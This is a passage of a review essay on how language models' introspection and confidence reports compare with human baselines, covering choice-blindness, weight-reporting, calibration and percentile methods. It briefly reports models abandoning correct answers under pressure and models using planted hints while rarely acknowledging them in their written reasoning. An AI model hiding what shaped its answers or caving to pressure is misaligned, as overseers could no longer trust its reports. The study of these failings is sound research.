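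Ackerman describes these abilities as different in kind from people's. One reason given is that people seem to have a clearer sense of whether they know a fact than of whether they can reason out an answer, and the models showed no such difference. That may be right, but no people played either game. Ackerman's slides for ICLR 2026, also titled *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), list human baselines for self-modelling as future work.

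### The reference points and the missing people

These studies use several standards, and a model can do well by one and badly by another.

| Reference point | Examples | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Zou and colleagues; Rubin and colleagues | A model that beats it isn't just guessing |
| False alarms | Lindsey; Lederman and Mahowald; Ferrara | Whether the model says yes regardless of what happened |
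| Another model | Binder and colleagues; Song, Mahowald and Hu; Naphade and colleagues | Whether the model has an advantage in predicting itself |
| An outsider using the text or a cheap method | Song, Lederman and colleagues; Singh and colleagues | Whether the answer was easy to get without introspection |
| Perfect accuracy | Ackerman | How far the model falls short of the ideal |

None of the studies in the table gave people the same test as the models. The grammar study comes closest: it used linguists' judgments to decide which sentences were correct, but did not test how well people could report their own grammatical knowledge. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), which does include people, uses a behavioural task to test models' understanding of themselves and others.

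A human baseline would be straightforward to get for some of these tests, such as Ackerman's two games, which people could also play. For concept injection, there is no human score to compare with Claude's 20% and no obvious way to get one, because, as Ferrara notes, an experimenter can't set a specific representation in someone's brain and then ask them about it.

The scores also describe models that are no longer the most capable. The newest commercial models in the table are GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Grok 4.1 Fast, which Naphade and colleagues tested. The autumn 2026 studies by Zou and Rubin and their colleagues used open-weight models, partly because injection requires access to a model's activations. Lindsey and Ackerman both found that newer or more capable models tended to do better, with exceptions, so the current leading models may well score higher, though these studies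 can't show by how much.

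## How do people and models compare on similar tests?

A few studies give people and models nearly the same test, covering the reasons for choices, swapped choices and confidence. Researchers can give a model a percentile if people did the same task under the same conditions and it is known how much people's scores really vary. If the tasks match but the spread among people is unknown or mostly noise, researchers can only say whether the model did better or worse than a typical person. If the tasks differ too much, comparing the scores means very little.

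### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted the attribute-weight task for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character's options differed on five attributes, which the researchers weighted randomly from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights.

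Next, the models made new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated the weights behind these choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and averaged ten answers. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' answers to the same questions, without the fine-tuning, had almost no correlation with these weights (0.10 and −0.01). The fine-tuned models were therefore not just guessing what most people want in a flat.

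In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

The third experiment used 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled. The models had to rely on their own ideas about questions such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. Training in reporting raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, so it also helped with preferences the models already had.

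This third experiment most resembles the human studies, but it is weaker evidence of introspection than the first. Another model with similar ideas about Jean Valjean might have reported the weights just as well, but the experiment didn't test this. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how to use the scale. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. They note that fine-tuning a model to have a preference might also make it describe that preference correctly without introspection.

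### Are the models as accurate as people?

Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with a human correlation of about 0.80 and conclude that models and people are similarly accurate. But the human figure averages one correlation per person, while each model figure is a single correlation across 500 pooled weights, five for each of 100 characters. Pooling can lower a score because differences in how people use the rating scale then count as errors.

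Morris and colleagues also reported pooled figures, which make a better comparison.

| Group | Reported against actual weights, pooled | After training in reporting |
|---|---|---|
| People, homes, same choices for all | 0.65 | – |
| People, homes, different choices | 0.74 | – |
| People, films | 0.52 | – |
| GPT-4o, instilled preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instilled preferences | 0.50 | 0.75 |
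| GPT-4o, existing preferences | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, existing preferences | 0.40 | 0.70 |

On these figures, the trained models match or beat people, and the untrained models do about as well as people did with films, or somewhat worse. Excluding people who used a single attribute lowers the human figures to 0.44, 0.58 and 0.43. Using a single attribute is an easy case that random weights rarely produce. The human figures are also not quite the same statistic as the models' figures, because they come from a regression that lets the relationship vary between people and between attributes.

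The tests themselves differ in ways that no choice of statistic can fix:

- People reported their own preferences. The models reported preferences that researchers had just trained into them, or ones they imagined for a character.
- People reported their weights after making 100 choices, which they could try to remember. The models had none of their choices in view, which makes their task harder.
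- People had nine attributes to rate and the models had five.
- People rated each attribute once, whereas averaging ten reports removed some of the noise from the models' answers.
- The human scores come from more than 200 people per study. One model played all 100 characters, so differences between the characters don't show how much models differ from one another.

The random weights also made it possible to get a high correlation with very rough knowledge. Suppose a model knows only whether each attribute counts for or against an option, and reports 50 or −50 accordingly. If it gets the direction right with probability p, and the true weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, the expected correlation is

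r = 0.87 × (2p − 1)

A model that always got the direction right would score 0.87, even with no information about how much each attribute mattered. Getting it right 81% of the time would give 0.54, and 93% would give 0.74. In the human task, nearly everyone wants a larger home and a better kitchen, so a good score probably depends more on knowing how much each attribute matters. The tests differ in too many ways for the results to support even a rough ordering of these models and people.

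A later study, *Worth the Weight*, gave 436 people and several models the same task, following a method that Cash and Oppenheimer had developed for people. Participants and models chose between homes that varied on six attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's did. Three newer models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were at least as accurate as people.

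This does support a rough ordering, with GPT-4o below the human average and the newer models level with it or above. The ordering also fits the modest scores that Plunkett and colleagues found for GPT-4o before training. A percentile would require knowing how much of the spread among the 436 people reflected real differences between them. The ordering is also only about accuracy. A model that can see its earlier choices could infer its weights from them, as Morris and colleagues' observers did with other people's choices, and newer models may be better at this. An observer control would help show whether this explains their higher accuracy.

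### Noticing a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested both people and models for choice blindness in the context of a common method for training language models. In this method, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to teach a model which responses to prefer.

Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of responses. After half of the choices, a new page presented a response as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of these pages, it was the response they had rejected. The page had no "A" or "B" label and did not show the other response, so people could detect the swap only by remembering what they had read.

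People detected 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, close to the 13% that participants noticed immediately in Johansson and colleagues' experiment with faces. One person chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The next page instead showed the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

Of the 50 people, 39 detected none of their four swaps. If everyone had had the same 9% chance of detecting each swap, about 34 would still have detected none, and luck could easily account for the other five. The result therefore isn't good evidence of a split between a few alert people and everyone else. A test with four swaps and such a low detection rate can hardly distinguish one person from another.

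The 9% figure also underestimates what people knew. Wu used language models, with manual checks, to classify each explanation by the response it seemed to describe.

| What the explanation drew on | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The person said the response was not the one they chose | 9% |
| The response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped response on the page | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

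In about a third of cases, people looking at the swapped-in response described the merits of the one they had actually chosen, so their explanations may have been accurate even though they didn't report the swap. Only a fifth of the explanations clearly drew on the wrong response. Nine people who had reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have noticed without saying so, and others may have worked it out only when the questionnaire prompted them.

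Wu then gave 200 pairs to each of fifteen models. After a model picked a response and explained its choice, Wu told it that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the fifteen models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. All these rates are far below the 91% of swaps that people failed to report.

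But the models could use the earlier text of the conversation, including their own answers, each time they replied. To reject the false statement, a model only had to check a few lines back, where it had written "Choice: B" and several sentences about why B was better. Anyone else with the transcript could have made the same correction. The people had no record of their choices and had to rely on memory. If they could have looked at a form where they had ticked "B", they would probably have caught far more of the swaps.

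Wu tested how much the transcript mattered by having the models give a label without an explanation in their first reply. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models became significantly worse, one improved, and six stayed nearly perfect. Wu concludes that some models were matching the new message against their earlier explanation, while others went back to the original responses.

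Even this version doesn't reproduce the human test, because the transcript still contained the label. DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false account of its choice about half the time even though it could still read the correct answer, so a lack of memory doesn't explain its errors. Removing the label as well would leave the model with no record of having chosen. It could only reread the two responses and make a new judgment about which it would prefer.

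The models also received a false statement about their choice, while people saw the wrong response presented as their own. How readily a model disagrees also affects the result. When Wu described the model's choice correctly but told it that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Many of these models had firmly corrected the false statement when it was worded calmly. Changing an answer under pressure is different from failing to notice a swap, but the result shows how strongly a message's wording can affect a model's answer.

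Wu's results therefore don't support ranking people and models on choice blindness. They show that a model can look almost perfect on one version of the test and about as good as chance on another.

### Confidence on the same questions

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) concludes that people and models can appear quite similar in how they monitor their own knowledge, but that many differences remain. To compare them directly, researchers need to give both the same questions and score calibration separately from sensitivity.

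*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared people and models on several kinds of question. In one study, people and two early chatbots, ChatGPT and Google's Bard, predicted the results of American football games and rated their confidence. A 2024 poster on the research reports that ChatGPT was well calibrated, Bard was somewhat overconfident and people were slightly underconfident.

On average, people were underconfident by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. If their scores followed a bell curve, about 54% of people were underconfident and 46% overconfident. The average therefore describes individuals poorly, and we could learn little about how any one person behaves from a model that matched it.

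On sensitivity, people and chatbots all did badly. The researchers measured it with a statistic called gamma. Take every pair of predictions in which one was right, one was wrong and the confidence ratings differed. Then

gamma = (pairs with more confidence in the right one − pairs with more confidence in the wrong one) / all such pairs

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that confidence doesn't indicate which predictions are right. The averages were between 0.05 and 0.24, with no significant differences between people and chatbots. Even at 0.24, the right prediction had the higher confidence rating in only 62% of the pairs compared, each of which had one right and one wrong prediction. Football games are hard to predict, so there may have been little for good self-monitoring to detect.

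A clearer difference appeared when people and models estimated their total score before and after a task. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that both tended to expect too high a score beforehand and then did about equally well on the task. Afterwards, only people seemed able to adjust their estimates. Someone who expected to get 18 questions right and got 15 would typically estimate about 16. This supports a rough ranking of people above those models at judging how they had just done. But each estimate covered a whole task, so the results don't show who was better at identifying their individual mistakes.

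The evidence on calibration and sensitivity is mixed and depends on the task. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that some commercial models have shown better sensitivity than people on particular tasks, but warns that these experiments often used fewer than 50 questions. It also describes a study in which models were underconfident on a coaching task, whereas most research finds them overconfident.

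### Overconfidence on hard questions

Larger studies of newer models usually leave people out. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their answers an 88% chance of being right, but 79% of the answers were right. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists had found in people by the 1970s.

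Michael and colleagues designed one of the six sets, LifeEval, to vary difficulty without changing the topic. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses their age at death and estimates the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance comes from American government life tables. On the hardest questions, which allowed an error of one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was below 10%.

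Models that reason at length before answering had confidence much closer to their accuracy over the whole set. Their confidence averaged 53.5% and their score 54.2%, against 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. An older model, Claude Haiku 3, was almost as confident on hard questions as on easy ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* also found that three older models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does. It reports that telling a model to answer as an expert or a layman changed its confidence but not its accuracy.

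The resemblance to people doesn't mean that models judge their confidence in the same way. Michael and colleagues point out that the pattern can arise in any system whose confidence is a noisy guide to its accuracy. When questions get harder, accuracy falls more than confidence does, so overconfidence grows. The study also can't show whether models are more or less overconfident than people, because people didn't answer the same questions.

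### Metacognitive efficiency in models

Researchers have also applied the M-ratio to models, to correct their sensitivity for how well they do the task. Servajean and Servajean used three tasks with two possible answers each, the kind the measure was designed for. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

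The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model used some, but not all, of the available evidence about its own accuracy. The ratios for GPT-5 and DeepSeek each varied little across the three tasks, while Mistral's varied by up to 0.20.

These ratios are close to the human median of about 0.8 that Guggenmos found, but no one tested people on the same sentences. People's M-ratios correlate only modestly between tasks, so their scores on other tasks are a poor baseline for these tasks. The models were also far more accurate on the first task than people usually are in confidence experiments, and the M-ratio corrects imperfectly for such differences. The models' efficiency is within the human range, but that range is so wide that it includes almost any plausible score.

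Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found similar M-ratios in six models, from 0.62 for a small Qwen model to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. Changing the confidence scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick. The models used the 0–100 scale crudely. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

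However, Dai and Wang's ratios measure something different from human ones. Many of their questions had four options or open-ended answers, so there was no two-option decision from which to calculate d′. They instead calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from how the model's confidence differed between right and wrong answers, using different cut-offs, so the ratio mostly compares the confidence ratings with themselves.

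Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains why this kind of calculation goes wrong, and withdrew his own earlier M-ratios because of it. When d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of confidence and correctness, the ratio stays close to 1 whatever the model's self-knowledge. He replaced it with a measure that works for any kind of question:

efficiency = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

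H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. On trivia questions, four small models scored between 0.15 and 0.30. Confidence here was the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, so these scores describe a signal inside the model rather than its self-reports.

Cacioli also had to correct the scoring. His automatic scorer had often rejected right answers that appeared inside longer sentences, missing 53% of them for one model and 26% for another. After the correction, Mistral's model fell from first to third of the four in efficiency. The same error could distort a comparison with people, since people and models tend to write answers of very different lengths.

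### Does a model know what it can do itself?

A model could get a good sensitivity score just by predicting which questions are hard for models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could answer a question and compared its reply with how it did. Then, when one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't, they checked whether the first did better.

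A model's confidence predicted its own performance only slightly better than it predicted another model's, and this advantage disappeared after Moran and Whiting adjusted for each model's overall accuracy. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because some models tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could.

Another model acting as an observer could therefore do about as well, so these confidence judgments give no evidence of privileged access. People may also rely on a general sense of which questions are hard, as Mazancieux and colleagues suggest. Moran and Whiting didn't test people, but researchers could use the same method to check whether a person's confidence predicts their own mistakes better than it predicts someone else's. Until they do, a model and a person may have similar sensitivity scores because both can spot a hard question, or because both know something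 about themselves.

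## How could a model be placed on a human distribution?

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed plan for comparing AI systems with the full spread of human ability. The plan is meant to track how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do everything a human mind can do. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. One is metacognition, defined as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them.

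### The DeepMind plan

Researchers could test the AI system on many tasks for each of ten faculties, using private questions that can't have been in its training data. They would give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. For each faculty, they would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

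The people should be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma). Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but they also want to predict how systems will do in real-world situations, which often require abilities people develop through schooling. They think a system below the median person on any faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world work, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample.

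Estimating the 99th percentile requires a very large sample. Out of 100 people, we would expect only one to score above it, so one person's lucky session could change the estimate a lot.

The plan also requires a single metacognition score for each person and system. People's scores on different metacognitive tasks correlate only modestly, so a model with a middling percentile could be very good at judging its answers and very bad at explaining its choices. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do, not how it does it. That is sensible for memory or reasoning, but whether a judgment counts as introspection depends partly on how the system got the information. A model that guessed its chance of being right from how hard the question looked would get full credit.

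### Human data since March 2026

When Burnell and colleagues published the plan in March 2026, they said that existing tests left large gaps in several areas, including metacognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon, who won one of the tracks, describes starting with metacognition but distrusting stated confidence, because a model might report well-calibrated numbers and then ignore them when it acts. Betting games seemed better to zxsimon, but the winning entry was a set of games for executive functions such as planning. Only five people had tried these games, which is enough to show that they are playable but too few to provide a human distribution.

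Google DeepMind does not appear to have published any human metacognition scores since then. The closest thing is another group's paper, *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It compared 18 models with 36 people: 12 engineers, 12 PhD students and 12 high-school students. These participants answered 153 questions on several kinds of awareness. On metacognition, even the lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 18%.

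We can't calculate a model's percentile from these data, because Li and colleagues report averages for three groups of people, not individual scores. The results are also compatible with people varying as much as models, or more, although Li and colleagues conclude that people perform much more consistently. On a typical test, the three human averages spanned about 9 points and the models' scores about 45. But each human average covers 12 people, which hides most of the differences between individuals. If individuals varied as much as the models did, we would expect three such averages to span only about 6 points.

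One of the metacognition tests is a questionnaire on which people and models rate their own metacognition, and Katyal and Fleming warned against this method.

### Faults in existing human baselines

Many AI tests have no human baseline. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, checked 101 reports that introduced tests of how well models answer questions about images. Fifty-two had no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people took part. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in 2025 and found faults including small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

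The conditions of the test can matter as much as the sample. Kang and colleagues had 100 people answer questions about images online. The images appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as people liked, and the question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it. Accuracy ranged from 67% with a brief glimpse and no advance question to 81% with unlimited time and the question shown beforehand. Thirteen of 20 models beat people in the harder condition, but only six did in the easier one.

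Researchers who study introspection must also decide whether to warn people that they will have to explain their decisions, and how soon afterwards to ask. Morris and colleagues told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, so anyone who uses the resulting scores as a baseline should give models a comparable instruction.

The answer key can also be wrong. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests, mostly about social situations, morality and humour. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether comments were supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. One comment, which said there was nothing wrong with discussing a woman's art, was officially labelled "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness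 69 out of 100 on average.

For subjective questions, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a model's answers with the whole spread of human answers. They distinguish human-like performance, where a model gives similar answers and makes similar mistakes to people, from human-level performance, where it is as accurate as people are. A model that confabulated in the same way as people would be human-like, but its reports would be false. Placing a model on a distribution of human introspective accuracy tests whether it is human-level, which requires a sound way to check how accurate the reports are.

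### Using the world population as the reference

Even a large human sample represents only the population it came from, which is often Western and well educated. Romero and colleagues propose to define the difficulty of a question by the share of the whole world's population, p, that would answer it correctly:

level = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a question that one person in ten would get right is at level 1, and a question that one in 100 would get right is at level 2. A model's level would show how rare its ability is among people. Romero and colleagues adjust the base for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge so that levels are comparable across them.

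Nobody has tested the whole world, so they estimate p with a language model. They give it a question, the success rate in a known group (such as pupils who took an international school test) and a description of that group, then ask it to estimate the rate for everyone alive, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language. They also used this method to predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions made small errors. That is encouraging, but a full sample of test-takers is much more similar to its own subgroups than to the world population.

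The method would be hard to apply to introspection because the right answer to a question like "Did size or kitchen quality matter more to you?" varies from person to person, and the question is easier for someone who cares only about size. Researchers could instead have the language model estimate the share of people who would reach a certain score on a whole task. But that estimate would depend on what the model's training data contain about how well people introspect. Those data partly consist of the same literature that decision scientists learned from, and those scientists underestimated how well people know their own weights. Until there are good human data to check the model's estimates against, they could repeat the scientists' mistake.

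### A panel is not a typical person

A human score of 100% can come from people who each fail about half the questions. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which lists a "human panel" at 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 show OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%, so the best models seem slightly worse than people when compared with the panel's score.

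The panel could score 100% without any one person solving every puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved each one in the final set. Critics have calculated from the ARC Prize Foundation's data that the average person solved at most 53% of the puzzles behind the published model scores, and the foundation has elsewhere given an average of 60%. By either figure, the leading models do far better on these puzzles than the average person.

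Suppose ten people try each puzzle, and each has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ − 10 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

so the panel gets credit for 99% of the puzzles. Even a puzzle that only one person in five can solve has a 62% chance of passing. Choosing puzzles that passed then raises the panel's score to exactly 100%.

A panel score would be even less informative for introspection. Morris and colleagues found enough people who described their own weights almost perfectly that nearly any group of ten would include two of them. The panel's score would be close to perfect however badly the other eight did.

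The foundation has published much fuller human data for its newer test, in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people. At least two people beat each game, but across the 25 public games people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of the games beat it, while only two of the 14 who tried another did.

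ARC Prize originally compared the number of moves a model needed with the number the second-best person needed, but switched to the median because one lucky player could set the standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* specifies that this is the median among people who completed the level. This is a higher standard than the median of everyone who tried, because it leaves out people who got stuck.

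### How noise changes a percentile

Even with individual scores from a good sample, a percentile can mislead if the scores are noisy. Suppose people average 0.60 on a test of self-report, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The scores follow a bell curve on a scale with no upper limit, and their reliability is 0.5, so half of the variance is noise. A model scores 0.90, and researchers have run it enough times to know that score almost exactly.

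The model is one standard deviation above the human average, which puts it at the 84th percentile of people's observed scores. But some of the people above 0.90 were just lucky. The standard deviation of people's true scores is smaller:

0.30 × √0.5 ≈ 0.21

The model scores 0.30 above the average, which is about 1.41 of these smaller standard deviations (about 0.21 each) and puts it at about the 92nd percentile of true scores.

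Noise in the human scores makes a precisely measured model look closer to the middle than it is. A model that scored 0.30 would be at the 16th percentile of observed scores but only the 8th of true ones. The effect grows as reliability falls. With the retest reliability of 0.42 that Rahnev found for the M-ratio with 400 trials, a model at the 84th percentile of observed scores would be at the 94th of true ones.

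If the model took the test only once, and its score was as noisy as a person's, its true score could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 1.32. That range runs from the 29th percentile of people's true scores to above the 99th. When a person scores 0.90 on the test, a psychologist would usually estimate her true score at about 0.75, because people with very high scores tend to have been lucky. This correction isn't justified for a model, because a model doesn't belong to the human population, so there is no reason to expect its true score to be near the human average.

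Burnell and colleagues want researchers to state how uncertain each score is. The main sources they list are the quality of the tasks, whether the tasks measure the right ability, and random variation in a model's answers. They don't separately discuss day-to-day changes in one person's score, which seem to be a large problem for measures of introspection.

### Does a model count as one subject or many?

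*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers from one model are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. Treating 1,000 runs of a model as 1,000 participants therefore exaggerates the sample size and makes the results look more certain than they are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this pseudoreplication, and advises reading a comparison of a few models as a description of those models, not of language models in general.

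Having a model play 100 different characters, as Plunkett and colleagues did, doesn't produce 100 independent subjects. A person's mistakes tend to be correlated because they come from one set of habits and beliefs. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that accurately simulating a population would require simulated individuals who are each consistent, not just varied answers.

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring one model precisely, but an average over many runs should be compared with the distribution of people's true scores. A single run should be compared with the distribution of their observed scores, because each person also had one attempt. If a model's runs were as noisy as people's sessions in the example above, one run would beat a randomly chosen person's session about 79% of the time, even though the model's true score is at the 92nd percentile.

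### Who should be in the comparison group?

Practice and coaching can change people's scores so much that trained and untrained people need separate distributions. Guided interviews more than doubled people's detection of swapped photographs, and training in reporting also helped GPT-4o. Researchers should therefore compare a model that has had no such training with untrained people. A model fine-tuned on correct reports is harder to match fairly, because psychologists rarely give people hundreds of examples with the right answers.

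The choice of people also matters, and a representative sample would include people with alexithymia. Li and colleagues excluded people with what they call underdeveloped or deteriorating cognitive function, for ethical reasons and because they lacked resources, though they acknowledged that testing them could be informative. Alexithymia doesn't clearly fall into that category.

Suppose a model scores higher than 45 of 90 people without alexithymia and all ten people with it. The model is at the 50th percentile if the people with alexithymia are excluded and the 55th if they are included. The 55th is the right figure for comparing the model with a randomly chosen adult, while the 50th would suit a comparison with people who have no known difficulty describing their feelings. In practice the gap could be smaller, because people with alexithymia may be no worse than others at reporting their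 reasons or their confidence.

### Equal access to a record

People and models should also have the same access to a record of what they did. In Wu's choice blindness experiment, models could reread their earlier answers, while people had to remember theirs. Such access can greatly affect a score even when nothing else about the model changes. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

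For those games, preserving the reasoning arguably makes the comparison fairer, because people also remember what they have just worked out. But in a test of introspection, the preserved reasoning may contain the answer. A model that reads "I chose B because it was cheaper" can repeat the reason without access to the process that produced the choice.

Researchers could give people the same transcript, or take it away from the model. Neither would make the conditions identical, because people would still have private memories and a model without the transcript would have none. The best option is probably to test people and models with and without a record, and publish a separate distribution for each condition. Scores with a record would show how well each can interpret its own past behaviour, and the difference between scores with and without it would show how much the record helped.

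### Scoring the margin over an observer

A distribution of raw accuracy would reward people whose preferences are easy to guess. A score that gives less credit for this is

margin = accuracy of self-reports − accuracy of an observer

Suppose Carla's reports about her choices score 0.80, and an observer who has seen the choices scores 0.75. A model's reports about its own choices score 0.65, and its observer scores 0.40. Carla is more accurate, but the model outscores its observer by more, 0.25 against 0.05, so its reports are stronger evidence that it has information an outsider lacks.

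A proposal posted on an online forum in August 2026 would use this margin to score a system's predictions of its own future behaviour, such as which of two options it will choose or whether it will refuse a request. Outside observers would make the same predictions after reading more of the system's history than the system itself retains. The researchers would hide the system's predictions from it so that it couldn't act them out, then create the situations in a later session. The proposal recommends publishing both accuracy scores alongside the margin, because a tie gives the same margin whether both scores are near chance or near perfect. Nobody has run the experiment, which would need a system with memory that lasts between sessions.

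A person who knows herself perfectly can still have only a small margin over an observer. If the observer scores 0.95, the margin can't exceed 0.05. Researchers could instead divide the margin by the gap between the observer's score and a perfect score of 1, but this can change the ranking. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people beat observers by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, but as a share of that gap, the advantage was about 46% for homes and 37% for films. Researchers should choose the formula before they see the data.

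Margins are also noisier than the scores they are calculated from. If the self-report and observer scores each have a typical error of 0.20, the difference between them has a typical error of about 0.28. Averaging four observers for each subject would reduce this to about 0.22 if their errors were independent. Ranking individuals by margin would therefore need longer tests than ranking them by raw accuracy.

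The observers have to be comparable. If people predicted other people's choices and a leading AI system predicted the model's, the margins would partly reflect the difference between the observers. Using the same observers for everyone would help, though human and AI observers may each predict their own kind better. Researchers could use both and take the more accurate one for each group of subjects.

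When the observers are good, the margin is a better score than raw accuracy for judging whether a person or model has privileged access. Raw accuracy is still the right score if the only question is whether a report is true, since a correct inference from past behaviour is as true as a correct introspective report.

### Tests that people can't take

Some AI introspection tests could have human distributions, while others can't.

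| What the model does | Could people do the same? |
|---|---|
| Reports the weights behind its choices | Yes, and they have |
| Rates its confidence in its answers | Yes, and they have |
| Predicts its own later choices | Yes, if they predict first and choose later |
| Avoids repeating an earlier answer that it can't see | Only if they no longer remember the answer |
| Reports which of two sentences it finds more probable | Partly, but nobody can read the probabilities from a brain |
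| Reports its temperature setting | No, because people have no such setting |
| Detects a concept injected into its activations | No |

Li and colleagues dropped two of their self-awareness tests from the human comparison because the tests didn't transfer to people. One checks whether a model recognises what it can't do, such as persuade someone with its good looks. The other measures how consistently a model answers a question like "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?" when asked ten times, but a person would remember her first answer.

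The most important test without a human equivalent is concept injection. Showing someone the word "bread" is more like putting it in a model's prompt than changing the model's activations, because the word reaches the person through the senses. Magnetic pulses act directly on the brain, but they can't insert the idea of bread. Recruiting more people therefore wouldn't make it possible to convert Claude's rate of detecting injected concepts into a human percentile.

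## Should AI be held to a human standard or a stricter one?

Suppose researchers had good data on how accurately adults describe their own reasons, and found that a model described its reasons more accurately than 70% of them. An engineer deciding whether to trust the model's next report would still want to know how often its reports are wrong. People disagree about whether to judge a model by how it compares with humans or by a fixed standard of accuracy.

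### The case for a human distribution

The most obvious fixed standard is perfection, but no one reaches it, so requiring it would imply that nobody introspects. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, more than half of participants named the wrong method when asked how they had made their last 100 choices. Yet people often think of introspective knowledge as especially secure, perhaps even immune to sceptical doubt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

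The human average is also a poor standard. In one choice blindness experiment, 27 of 60 people noticed none of the swaps. A model that noticed one swap in three would have scored higher than those 27 people but just below the average.

Failures that seem to disqualify models are also common in people. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the correct answer came first in every multiple-choice example in the prompt, and models then tended to choose the first option. When researchers planted hints about an answer, models used them but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning. Shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study also favoured one position, and none of them mentioned it.

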